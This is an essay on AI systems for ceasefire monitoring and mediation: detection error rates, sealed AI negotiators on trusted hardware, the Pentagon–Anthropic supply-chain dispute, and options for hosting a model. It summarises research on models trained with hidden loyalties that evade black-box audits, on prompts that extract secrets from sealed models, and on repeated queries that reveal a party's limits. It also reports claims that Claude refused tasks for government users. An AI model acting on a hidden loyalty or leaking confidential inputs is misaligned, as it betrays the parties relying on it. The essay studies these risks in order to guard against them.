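
In January 2026, a group of mainly European governments declared in Paris that the United States would lead continuous monitoring of any ceasefire in Ukraine. A special commission would decide who was responsible for any breach, a power the OSCE mission lacked, and choose the remedies. However, the declaration set no standard of accuracy for the monitoring, and Russia was not a party to it.

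### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose sensors along a quiet ceasefire line register 10,000 events a day. Ten are violations, and the rest are things like passing trucks, quarry blasts and farmers' fires. An AI system catches 99% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other events.

| | Violations | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in a day | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Events the system flags | 9.9 | 99.9 | 109.8 |

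The system raises about 110 alarms, and only about 10 of them, or 9%, are real. Its developer could truthfully advertise that it classifies 99% of events correctly. A system that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9% correctly, because violations are rare.

Each side could exploit the false alarms. A government looking for a reason to resume the war could publish the alarms that blamed its enemy. A government that really had moved a rocket launcher could reply that more than nine in ten alarms are mistaken. Automatic sanctions based on the raw number of alarms would be unworkable. The number of false alarms would typically differ from its average by about ten by chance, so a side could double the real violations from ten to twenty without anyone being sure that something had changed.

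A second check helps a lot if it uses different evidence. If another test with the same error rates examined the 110 alarms, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first system's, it would confirm about 9.8 real violations and one false alarm. The Sinai operators did something similar when they looked through a telescope after a ground sensor went off. But two AI models that analyze the same blurred image are likely to make the same mistake, so the second would add much less.

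False alarms are a much smaller problem when the ceasefire is failing. If 800 of the 10,000 events were violations, close to the OSCE's daily count in 2019, the same system would flag 792 of them and 92 harmless events, so 90% of its alarms would be real. A system tested during heavy fighting could therefore look reliable, then produce mostly false alarms once the truce began to hold. Developers should report what share of alarms are real under quiet conditions, because that is when a mistaken accusation could do the most damage.

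### Who fired, and on whose orders?

Even a perfect detector would leave open the main question of who started the fighting. Fortna (2004) points out in *Interstate Peacekeeping* that the side under fire seldom needs a monitor to know it is being attacked. A government that breaks a ceasefire can lose aid and diplomatic support, so it has reason to claim that the other side started it. A monitor is useful as a referee who can tell an unprovoked attack from a reply to one. It also gives a leader an alternative to shooting back, since lodging a complaint looks less weak than doing nothing.

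To assign blame, the monitor has to establish what happened, where the shot came from, who controlled the weapon and whether a commander ordered the shot. Sensors are most reliable on the earlier questions. Suppose a system correctly identifies the explosion 99% of the time, the firing position 90% of the time and the group at that position 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 71% of the time, and those three findings still don't show whether a commander ordered the shot.

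This limits what better detection can do for a guarantor. In the previous section, raising the chance of detection from 50% to 90% cut the penalty needed to deter side A from 3 to about 1.7. If the guarantor can establish responsibility for only 60% of the violations it detects, the chance that a violation is both detected and attributed is 54%, and the required penalty rises to about 2.8.

On 19 October 2025, nine days into the Gaza ceasefire, an attack in Rafah killed two Israeli soldiers, according to the Israeli army. Israel blamed Hamas and launched airstrikes that killed dozens of people. Hamas said it had lost contact with its fighters in that area months earlier. A drone might have shown where the attackers came from, but an investigator would have needed access to Hamas's communications, or its cooperation, to check whether it had lost contact with its fighters.

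A government may also stage an incident. On 26 November 1939, shells landed near the Soviet village of Mainila, close to the Finnish border. The Soviet Union blamed Finland, rejected its offer of a joint investigation and invaded four days later. Historians generally believe that Soviet guns fired the shells. Acoustic sensors could have supported Finland's account, but they would hardly have stopped a government that only wanted an excuse to invade. They might have made more difference to other governments that were deciding which side to help.

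Evidence can be fake too. On 18 February 2022, separatist leaders in eastern Ukraine released videos announcing an emergency evacuation because of a supposed Ukrainian attack plan. The files' metadata showed that they had recorded them two days earlier. AI now makes it easy to produce convincing pictures and sound, and a careful forger would change the date in the metadata too.

Monitors can protect their own recordings by having each camera add a digital signature, a code that shows which device made a file and reveals any later change. But a signature cannot show whether a recorded attack was staged. It also doesn't help with footage from a bystander's phone, which may be the only record of what happened in an area the monitors could not enter.

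The parties could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance how much evidence is enough to name a culprit, and by letting both sides examine the original recordings as well as the AI's conclusion. They would also need to accept that some cases will stay unsolved. The Americans in the Sinai named no culprit for 21 of the 90 violations they reported, and the agreement survived. It might have collapsed if every report had automatically triggered a penalty, because the Americans would then have had to guess who was responsible.

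## Proposals for a sealed AI that hears both sides' secrets

Sensors cannot show the worst terms a government would accept, and governments may hide that limit even from a mediator, who could leak it or use it to press for concessions. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed sealing an AI model inside a computer. Both sides would tell it their limits, and it would reveal only whether a deal was possible and on what terms.

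### How the design works

Suppose two governments are negotiating over a disputed port. Side A holds it and would give it up for $40 million or more, and side B would pay up to $60 million. Any price in between suits both, but neither knows the other's limit. The sealed AI would work like this:

1. The two governments agree on a model and on its instructions, including what it may reveal.
2. They load it into a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed to run a program in isolation, even from the computer's owner, and to prove which program is running.
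3. Each government asks for that proof. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program, adds a random number that the government has just chosen, and signs both with a secret key. The random number shows that the proof is new.
4. Each government sends its limits and its reasons in encrypted form, which only the sealed program can read.
5. The model returns terms that both could accept, or "no deal", and the program deletes everything the governments sent.

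Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google (2025) set out most of this design in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. They would restrict the model to a list of permitted answers and let it remember nothing between uses. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies a similar idea to inventors, who cannot safely describe an invention to an investor because the investor might use it without paying. AI agents for the two sides would discuss the invention inside the sealed hardware. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains that the program releases a binding agreement if the agents reach a deal and deletes the discussion if they don't. Japan faced the same problem as these inventors in 1904, because it could not prove its strength without revealing its war plan.

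Some of the hardware for this already exists. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's current chips can protect a model, its inputs and its answers in memory and on the links between processors. Deleting the data is harder to guarantee. Shumailov and colleagues noted in early 2025 that graphics processors then had no built-in way to ensure deletion, so operators might have to cut the power between uses.

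Isolation also doesn't stop a model from giving secrets away in its answers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a prototype built with three small language models. Questions written to extract secrets succeeded in 49% to 100% of tests. After Duddu and He trained the models to resist such questions and added another model to check and rewrite the answers, the success rate fell to 4% or less. At 4%, someone who could make 25 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The tests counted only names, places, dates and contact details as secrets, so they didn't measure how often a model would reveal the minimum terms a government would accept.

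Limiting the model to a short list of permitted answers would prevent most such leaks, because a model that can reply only with a price or "no deal" cannot reproduce a confidential document. But it also could not explain its proposal or suggest a trade nobody had thought of, and those abilities are the main reason to use a language model.

The prototype partly solves an earlier problem, that erasing secrets also erases the proof of any lies the system told. Its hardware signs a fingerprint of every input and output, which can be kept after the texts are erased. If A later published its submission, anyone could check that it was genuine. The program would have to mix a random string into each submission before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, B could fingerprint every likely price and see which one matched.

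### Cryptography instead of a sealed box

Since the 1980s, cryptographers have known how to do some of this without a trusted machine. In secure multi-party computation, the parties' own computers exchange scrambled messages to work out an answer together, and no party learns more than the answer reveals. In the classic example, two millionaires find out who is richer without disclosing their fortunes. Two governments could use the same method to find out whether B's limit is higher than A's. The security depends on mathematics, and in some versions on the parties not colluding, rather than on a chip maker's honesty.

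However, someone must first write the question as a precise calculation. That is easy for "Is 60 more than 40?" but not for "Would joint customs posts satisfy a government that fears arms smuggling?" A language model can consider the second question, but running one under this kind of cryptography is very slow. Duddu and He cite a two-party system that takes about eight minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word) with a small model, so a 400-token answer would take more than two days. Negotiators in talks that last for months could wait that long, but the most capable models are far larger and would take much longer. On trusted hardware, models run at nearly their normal speed.

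Cryptography is the better choice for simple, well-defined jobs. Russia and Ukraine could use it to find the names that appear on both sides' lists of prisoners without showing each other the rest. Different spellings of the same name would complicate the matching, and a language model might help with that.

### A mediator that can act

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a mediator that can act for any party that chooses to hand over its decision. Suppose two armies must each withdraw or stay. If both withdraw, each gets 3, and if both stay, each gets 1. If only one withdraws, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each army does better by staying, whatever the other does, so both stay.

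Now a mediator announces that it will withdraw both armies if both sides hand over their decisions. If only one side does, the mediator will keep that side's army where it is. A side that hands over its decision gets 3 if the other does the same, while a side that refuses can get no more than 1. Both therefore do well to hand over their decisions, which Monderer and Tennenholtz call a mediated equilibrium. The mediator doesn't need to know either side's secrets and punishes nobody, but both sides must be sure that it will do what it announced.

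It must also actually control the decisions, and software could not withdraw an army whose officers still took orders from their capital. The sealed negotiator only reports possible terms, so it would not solve the commitment problem if B feared that A would grow stronger and demand the port back.

### Why the sides would still shade the truth

AI agents already bargain over small things. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes Anthropic's Project Deal, in which about seventy people authorised Claude agents to buy and sell for them. The paper examines when more information helps such agents create value and when it leads them to demand terms that make the overall outcome worse. One option it discusses is giving exact preferences only to a mediator that doesn't pass them on.

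*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a more ambitious version in which each side would have an AI delegate that learned what that side wanted. The delegates would negotiate through a neutral system that could keep secrets. Forethought admits that the security needed for high-stakes talks isn't possible today, and that nobody has solved how to make a delegate serve its side's real interests instead of flattering it. It also warns that secret coordination could help companies fix prices or plotters plan a coup.

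Forethought accepts one further limit that better engineering can't remove. "Impossibility theorems" mean that a party will sometimes gain by misleading even a perfectly discreet mediator. The best known of these results for a sale is the one that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit, the two limits are unrelated, and nobody can be sure in advance whether a deal is possible. Then no procedure can guarantee all of the following:

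- each side does best by telling the truth if the other does
- neither side expects to lose by taking part
- no outsider adds money
- a deal happens whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's

In the port example, suppose the sealed model sets the price halfway between the two reported limits. Honest reports of $40 million and $60 million give a price of $50 million. If B reports $52 million instead, the price falls to $46 million and B saves $4 million. A has the same reason to overstate its limit.

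Suppose each side thinks the other's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $100 million. In one stable pattern, B reports two-thirds of its limit plus $8.3 million, and A reports two-thirds of its limit plus $25 million. If B's true limit is $60 million and A's is $40 million, B reports $48.3 million and A reports $51.7 million. The model returns "no deal", although the two sides had $20 million to share.

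Under this pattern, a deal happens only when B's limit is at least 25 above A's. The two sides miss 44% of the deals that would have benefited both. The missed deals are the least valuable, so the loss is only about 16% of the total possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, under these assumptions, no procedure without outside money can achieve a larger total gain on average. A more intelligent model would not help, because the sides' incentives cause the loss.

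An outsider could give both sides a reason to be honest by paying them, but in this example the payments would on average equal the whole value of the deals. Donors sometimes pay heavily for peace, as in Mozambique.

The theorem doesn't cover every war. If both sides agreed on who would probably win and were unsure only of each other's costs, they could divide the prize according to their chances of winning. Both would prefer that to fighting, so neither would need to reveal its costs. When their strength is secret, the sides may need a rule that sometimes lets talks fail, like the one Hörner and colleagues designed.

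### What "no deal" gives away

Even if the computer keeps each side's secrets perfectly, a party can still work out something about them from the answer. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) calls this "acceptable leakage" and notes that it affects both secure multi-party computation and trusted hardware. The leakage may be small for one answer but adds up quickly over many.

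Suppose A's limit is 40 on a scale of 0 to 100, and B wants to find it. B pretends to have a different limit each time, and the model outputs only whether a deal is possible.

| Query | Limit B reports | Answer | A's limit must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Deal | 0 and 50 |
| 2 | 25 | No deal | 25 and 50 |
| 3 | 37.5 | No deal | 37.5 and 50 |
| 4 | 43.75 | Deal | 37.5 and 43.75 |
| 5 | 40.63 | Deal | 37.5 and 40.63 |
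| 6 | 39.06 | No deal | 39.06 and 40.63 |
| 7 | 39.84 | No deal | 39.84 and 40.63 |

Each answer halves the range, so seven answers narrow it to 100 / 2<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.8, and B then knows A's limit to within one point. If the model also gave a price halfway between the two reports, a single answer could be enough. For example, if B reported 60 and saw a price of 50, B would conclude that A had reported 40.

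Deleting the inputs gives A some protection, because A must submit its limit again before B can make another query, and A could refuse or change its figure. But a real negotiation covers many issues, and both sides would have honest reasons to try dozens of packages. It would be hard to distinguish a government exploring options from one trying to find its enemy's limit.

The two governments could make every "deal" binding, so that B could not walk away after the first query. But B could then start with a very low offer and raise it slowly, since it would lose nothing from a "no deal". Allowing only one attempt would prevent this, but if it failed, both sides might want another and could agree to change the rule. The program could also sometimes answer "no deal" at random, which would make each answer less informative but would lose some real deals.

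### Evidence that one side controls

A government trying to correct its enemy's misjudgement needs the model to check facts, such as how many of the government's missiles work. Forethought sketches an AI auditor for jobs of this kind. Two organisations would hire it jointly and agree on the questions. It would examine one side's confidential records, request anything that seemed missing, and report its conclusions and whether it had enough access. The operators would then delete the records from its servers. Forethought considers this technologically difficult because the most useful versions may need very high reliability. It suggests legal and financial audits among possible early uses.

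Financial auditors can compare a company's books with its bank's records, but in a war one side may control all the evidence. Suppose a government is equally likely to be strong or bluffing. A strong government can assemble a convincing file 90% of the time, and a bluffing one can forge such a file 30% of the time. A convincing file raises the chance that the government is strong from 50% to 75%. If the bluffer can practise until its forgeries succeed 80% of the time, the same file raises the chance only to 53%.

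The sealed design makes it easier to practice with forgeries, because both governments must examine the model before they approve it and could keep a copy to test them on. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that open models give attackers this opportunity, but say full verification on trusted hardware more or less requires an open model.

One advantage of the design is that the sealed model could compare A's file with evidence that A did not control. B may have its own intelligence about A's missiles but be unwilling to show it to anyone, because that could expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. B could submit it to the model instead. The comparison would help only if B believed the result, even if it contradicted B's own analysts and the model could not explain why without revealing A's secrets.

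A side's resolve is much harder to check than its weapons. A cabinet can record a decision to fight, show the minutes to the model, and change its mind a week later.

### Whose model would it be?

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, the researcher Carl Shulman discussed how rivals might come to trust the same AI. He expects this to be relatively easy once the science of AI is mature, because each country could train its own system and compare the answers. The hard period comes earlier, when one country or company is well ahead. Its rivals can't build an equally good model, and it may refuse to hand over its own because that would give away its bargaining advantage.

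Even a rival that received the model could not be sure what it would do. A model may have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it would secretly serve someone other than its declared principals. It could behave impartially in ordinary use and favour one side only in rare circumstances. Shulman compares this with the difficulty Russia or China would have checking Microsoft Windows for secret American access. Their experts might find one flaw but could not be certain of finding them all. A government may also openly pressure a model's maker, and no inspection of the model would reveal that in advance.

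The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that both sides could inspect all the training data and then repeat the training to see whether they got the same model. Shulman thought this too optimistic, because people have managed to hide vulnerabilities even in software whose code is public. But he agreed that the approach would help, since a fuller record gives a saboteur more chances to make a revealing mistake.

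He also mentioned letting several models vote. If each of three models had a 10% chance of being corrupt, and the chances were independent, at least two would be corrupt only about 3% of the time. But the chances would not be independent if the models shared a maker or much of their training data. Two enemies would probably each nominate one model and disagree about the third.

Shulman's most promising idea is to have a weaker model cross-examine a stronger one, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. A country with less advanced AI could make the stronger model commit to predictions in advance, demand recorded experiments and look for contradictions. He thought this might close part of the gap. In the port example, B's own model could easily confirm that a proposed price was below B's limit, but it would need to see A's secrets to confirm that "no deal" was true. It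 would therefore have to work inside the sealed computer too, and B could then use the model's objections to smuggle information out.

### Looking for a hidden loyalty

Tests from outside the model have so far done poorly at detecting hidden loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made models of three sizes that favoured a particular politician in narrow circumstances. They then tested for the loyalty with five kinds of questions and prompts, without looking inside the models. Tests that did not name the politician never detected the loyalty, even when they included the circumstances that triggered it. When the tests did name the politician, the highest detection rate was 17% of attempts, and several methods still detected nothing.

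Each side would at least know whose influence to suspect. Russian experts would test an American model for loyalty to the United States. If each attempt had a 17% chance of exposing such a loyalty, they would soon succeed. But in another set of models, the rate was about 3% at best, even when testers had the name of the suspected party.

A series of clean tests is also weak evidence of neutrality. After 300 tests without a warning sign, an auditor can be 95% confident only that such signs would appear in fewer than 1% of similar conversations. If the AI's loyalty to one side depended on events in the last week of a real war, it might never appear in a test.

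Screening the training data was more successful. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how suspicious samples of the data looked. When an eighth of the data showed the disloyal behaviour, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were examples of it. When about 3% did, one of three was. These counts are very small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attacks might evade such screening. They also cite work in which researchers recovered hidden objectives by studying a model's internal workings after direct questioning had failed. Both approaches require the developer to give its rival the kind of access that Shulman expects it to resist.

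Rivals could avoid some of this by building the model together. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers how competing AI systems might build a shared overseer to check their commitments. If several systems of similar ability took part, none could easily bias it in secret. The same reasoning could apply to states. But according to the essay, even a highly capable actor probably couldn't reliably read the intentions of a very complex network. It notes that after years of effort, researchers still mostly fail to understand the 302 neurons of a small worm.

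### Chips, warheads and shared equipment

The two sides would have to trust the hardware as well as the model. The proof that the agreed program is running depends on the manufacturer's keys, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that the proof shows which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. Researchers have also broken the protection on several current designs through physical access, which whoever housed the machine would have. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips. A government with such a secret might be able to forge the proof and run a different program.

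Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. They want to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead, but the owner can't let them see its design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on detectors with an "information barrier". Such a device measures radiation but shows only a green or red light, much as the sealed model would output only "deal" or "no deal".

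The difficulty was deciding who should build it. A device built by the warhead's owner might accept a dummy as real, and one built by the inspectors might secretly record the warhead's design. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but none has yet been used under a treaty to confirm that a warhead is real. Simpler checks did work. Beginning in 1988, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Soviet, and later Russian, missile factory, where they could X-ray containers big enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

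One way to reduce suspicion is to build ten identical devices, pick one at random for use and let the other side take apart the remaining nine. If someone had tampered with one device, there would be a 90% chance that it was among those nine. Inspectors might still fail to recognise tampering in a chip with billions of parts. The method doesn't help with the model, because any hidden loyalty would be in every copy.

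Another way is to keep the equipment simple. In 2019 the Princeton researchers Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser presented a prototype detector built around a 1970s processor. Experts can examine the processor thoroughly, and nobody would have had reason to sabotage it for this purpose when it was made. Egypt and Israel could trust the old sensors in the Sinai for much the same reason. But no processor that simple could run a language model capable of negotiating a peace agreement.

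Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful about agreements that limit AI itself. They conclude that states could verify many of these agreements without speculative technology and, with serious effort, could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years. One of their schemes combines special verification hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked and that can run private computations. But they expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

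Such a data centre could also run a sealed negotiator. Building the centre would take money and years of cooperation, which two governments already at war are unlikely to provide. Rivals still at peace could build one to verify an AI agreement and practise using it to negotiate minor disputes, so that they would already have it in a serious crisis.

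## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: who controls the model

Sealed hardware can protect the information a model receives, but somebody still has to train the model and replace it when it goes out of date. In 2026 the US government argued in court that this power made one of its own suppliers, Anthropic, a security risk. Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude models. The court papers set out in detail what a maker can and can't do to a model after handing it over.

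### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind.

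On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the second that it was essential to the country. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

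Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use. Anthropic had to challenge the designation in separate courts, one for each law.

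On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, and that the evidence did not show a genuine fear of sabotage. The day after Hegseth's formal determination, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

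On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) said on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the designation under the 2018 law was still in force, but Lin's ruling had set aside the one under section 3252.

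### Why two judges saw a risk in the maker's influence

Lin and the appeals judges focused on different stages of a model's lifecycle. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that once Claude is running on a military network, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot see what users type, alter the model or switch it off. The Department tests each new version before approving it. The ban on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

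In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. Anthropic had no off switch, but the majority was also concerned about newer versions, because the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Each newer model the Department adopts would include whatever Anthropic had trained into it.

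The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, so the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It did not accuse Anthropic of malice. After an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad, officials feared that the company might disable its software. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Department called in real time, but a commander in the middle of a battle can't wait for a supplier's answer.

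Some of the evidence was weak. The one refusal Lin discussed, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Department before it acted that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, and that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly warns that the ruling could turn the law into a means of coercion.

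Every AI company shapes its models through training, so the majority's reasoning about influence applies to all of them. Anthropic differed because it refused a contract term. The majority said so when it rejected the company's free-speech claim, in the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). In practice, the supply chain risk label depended less on how much influence a maker had than on whether it agreed not to use that influence to limit the military.

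### How this looks to a rival

The Pentagon had far more protection against Anthropic than Russia or China would have against an American mediator. It vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. It could test every version of the model, run it on its own networks, and threaten to compel the company under American law. If a government with these protections still calls a supplier's influence an unacceptable risk, a rival without them has more reason to doubt an American mediator.

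That inference assumes the Pentagon meant what it said, which Lin did not believe. If she was right, a rival might draw the worse conclusion that Washington has shown it will punish an AI company for saying no, and that during a war it could press the company for much more than a contract term.

An AI mediator does have one advantage over an army's AI, which is that it can work without updates. Two governments could test one version of a model, freeze it and use it for six months of talks. Neither would want it to improve halfway through. A system that monitors a ceasefire for ten years would need updates, because people will find new ways to deceive it. The agreement could require both sides to approve each new version, but a side that was cheating would then have a reason to keep the old one.

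The dispute could also make Anthropic look more independent, because a company that simply did what Washington wanted would have signed. Refusing was costly, and in Fearon's account of signals, bluffers avoid costly acts. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million. It also gave the court evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

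Anthropic resisted the Pentagon on behalf of Americans. Its surveillance limit did not protect foreigners, and it described itself in court as an American company committed to US national security. An Iranian negotiator would learn that Anthropic sometimes defies its government, but not whether it would do so for Iran's benefit. Independence from a government also does not make a company neutral, because a company that defends its own values despite serious harm to itself will probably train those values into its mediator too.

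### The prosecutor's email

A government can interfere with an AI mediator without changing the model. In February 2025, the Trump administration imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider.

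Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. The two accounts can both be true, since the official could lose his mailbox while his colleagues kept theirs. But Microsoft did not make clear who had decided to disconnect him. When Washington sanctioned four of the court's judges in June, Microsoft told the New York Times that it had changed its policies and had not suspended their accounts. The court still decided later that year to replace its Microsoft office software with an open-source German product.

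Peace talks often involve people under sanctions. Dmitriev, the Russian envoy who recommended consulting AI about a draft agreement, came under American sanctions in 2022. If Russia and Ukraine used an AI mediator hosted by an American company, a new sanctions order could bar one delegation from using it. The United States could grant an exemption before the talks began, but a later administration could withdraw it.

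### Four other arrangements

Negotiators could try to avoid depending on one company by changing who builds the model or where it runs.

| Arrangement | Who could alter it | Who could withdraw it | Who could outmatch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly built model | Staff from either country, with the other's staff nearby | Either government, by pulling out money, people or computers | A country with a better model that it keeps secret |
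| Open-weight model that each side runs | The maker before release; each side in its own copy | Nobody, once both sides have copies | Anyone with a better closed model |
| Panel of models from rival countries | Each maker in its own model | Each maker or its government | A side with a better model than any on the panel |
| Model hosted by a neutral state or the UN | The maker, and anyone who gains control of the machines | The host, or a supplier it depends on | Anyone with a better model than the hosted one |

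In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging one of the best American AI companies with one of the best Chinese ones. Both governments would fund the lab, which would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also get roughly equal shares of the computing power for running the models, since a good model is of little use to a country that can run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival can run.

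The proposal is meant to end an AI race, so it would need changes to produce a mediator. Two national versions would bring back the partiality that joint ownership was supposed to remove, so the countries would have to adapt a third version together. Goldstein and Salib recognise that either country might build a better model in secret. They propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world, but nobody could be sure that it was. American law might also be an obstacle. If the Pentagon can exclude an American company because of what it might train into the next version, it would probably not accept a laboratory half staffed by Chinese researchers. And a model owned by Washington and Beijing would be neutral, at best, between those two, so Taiwan would have little reason to trust it.

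Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. No company can change or switch off a copy that a government already has, and both sides can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that their copies are identical. The drawback is that the strongest models are usually closed.

A lag of a few months would hardly matter for drafting a customs agreement, but it would matter more if one side used a stronger closed model to search for arguments or documents that fooled the open one. Freezing the model also widens the gap. If talks lasted 18 months and closed models kept improving at the same pace, a model that started three months behind would finish 21 months behind. If each government runs its own copy on its own computers, each has an adviser. To hear both sides' secrets, one copy must run on a machine that both trust, so they would still have to agree on who hosts it.

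A panel of models from rival makers would use that rivalry to make its findings more credible. If an American and a Chinese model examined the same footage and both concluded that an American ally had fired first, the ally could not easily dismiss the finding as Chinese propaganda. Milosevic may have believed Russia's envoy for a similar reason. Panels are less useful when the models reach different conclusions, or when one maker withdraws its model to block a decision.

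The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, set up in 1981 after the hostage crisis, offers a way to deal with both problems. Each government appoints three of its nine members, those six choose the other three, and an outside authority chooses if they can't agree. A treaty could name a similar authority for choosing AI models before any dispute arose. But the neutral members would often have the deciding votes, and there may be few capable models that neither side associates with the United States or China.

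A neutral host could keep both sides from controlling the machines, but the machines' maker might still favor one side. For decades, governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. In 2020 Greg Miller of the Washington Post reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines. American intelligence was reading Egypt's messages during the 1978 Camp David talks, while the American president was mediating between Egypt and Israel. The UN has a different weakness as a host, because it depends on member states for money and would have to get its chips from their companies.

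For a single round of talks, the best of these options is probably an open-weight model that both sides have tested and frozen, running on jointly guarded machines in a third country. This avoids the risk of the model being withdrawn, though the model would be somewhat less capable. It would not remove a hidden loyalty that the maker had already built in. For monitoring, where the system must assess evidence for years, a panel of models is more attractive because they can check one another as they change.

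### What the owner gains

The maker or host of a successful AI mediator would gain power even if it never cheated. Suppose a dozen ceasefires relied on one company's system to classify explosions, match prisoner lists and release aid. The company's home government could then threaten to restart several conflicts by cutting off the service. Countries that relied on the system would become reluctant to offend that government, and the system would become harder to replace as it supported more settlements.

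An owner that cheated could do so by a small amount in many settlements. Suppose a fair system would give the owner's allies half of what is in dispute on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across settlements. If the owner raised the average to 52%, the bias would amount to two standard errors only after about 100 comparable settlements. No region has that many similar disputes in a generation, and each government would see only a result that looked reasonable.

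Unequal access could have a larger effect than deliberate bias. In the port example, A would sell for $40 million or more and B would pay up to $60 million. If B's system were better at working out A's limit, B might get the port for $44 million instead of $50 million. A would still gain from the deal, so it would sign and probably comply. Better AI on one side need not make peace less likely. But if B spent the $6 million it saved on weapons and better AI, A would start the next negotiation in a weaker position.

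AI companies already decide who gets their best systems first. Anthropic briefed senior American officials before releasing its Mythos model to anyone outside the company in April 2026, and it later gave government partners access. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model only weeks after the president told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic released Mythos for cybersecurity, but a government could get early access to a better negotiating model in the same way. A rule giving both delegations the same model and computing power would help in the conference room, but the richer government could still run each draft through a better system at home.

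## Proposals for AI that enforces a treaty

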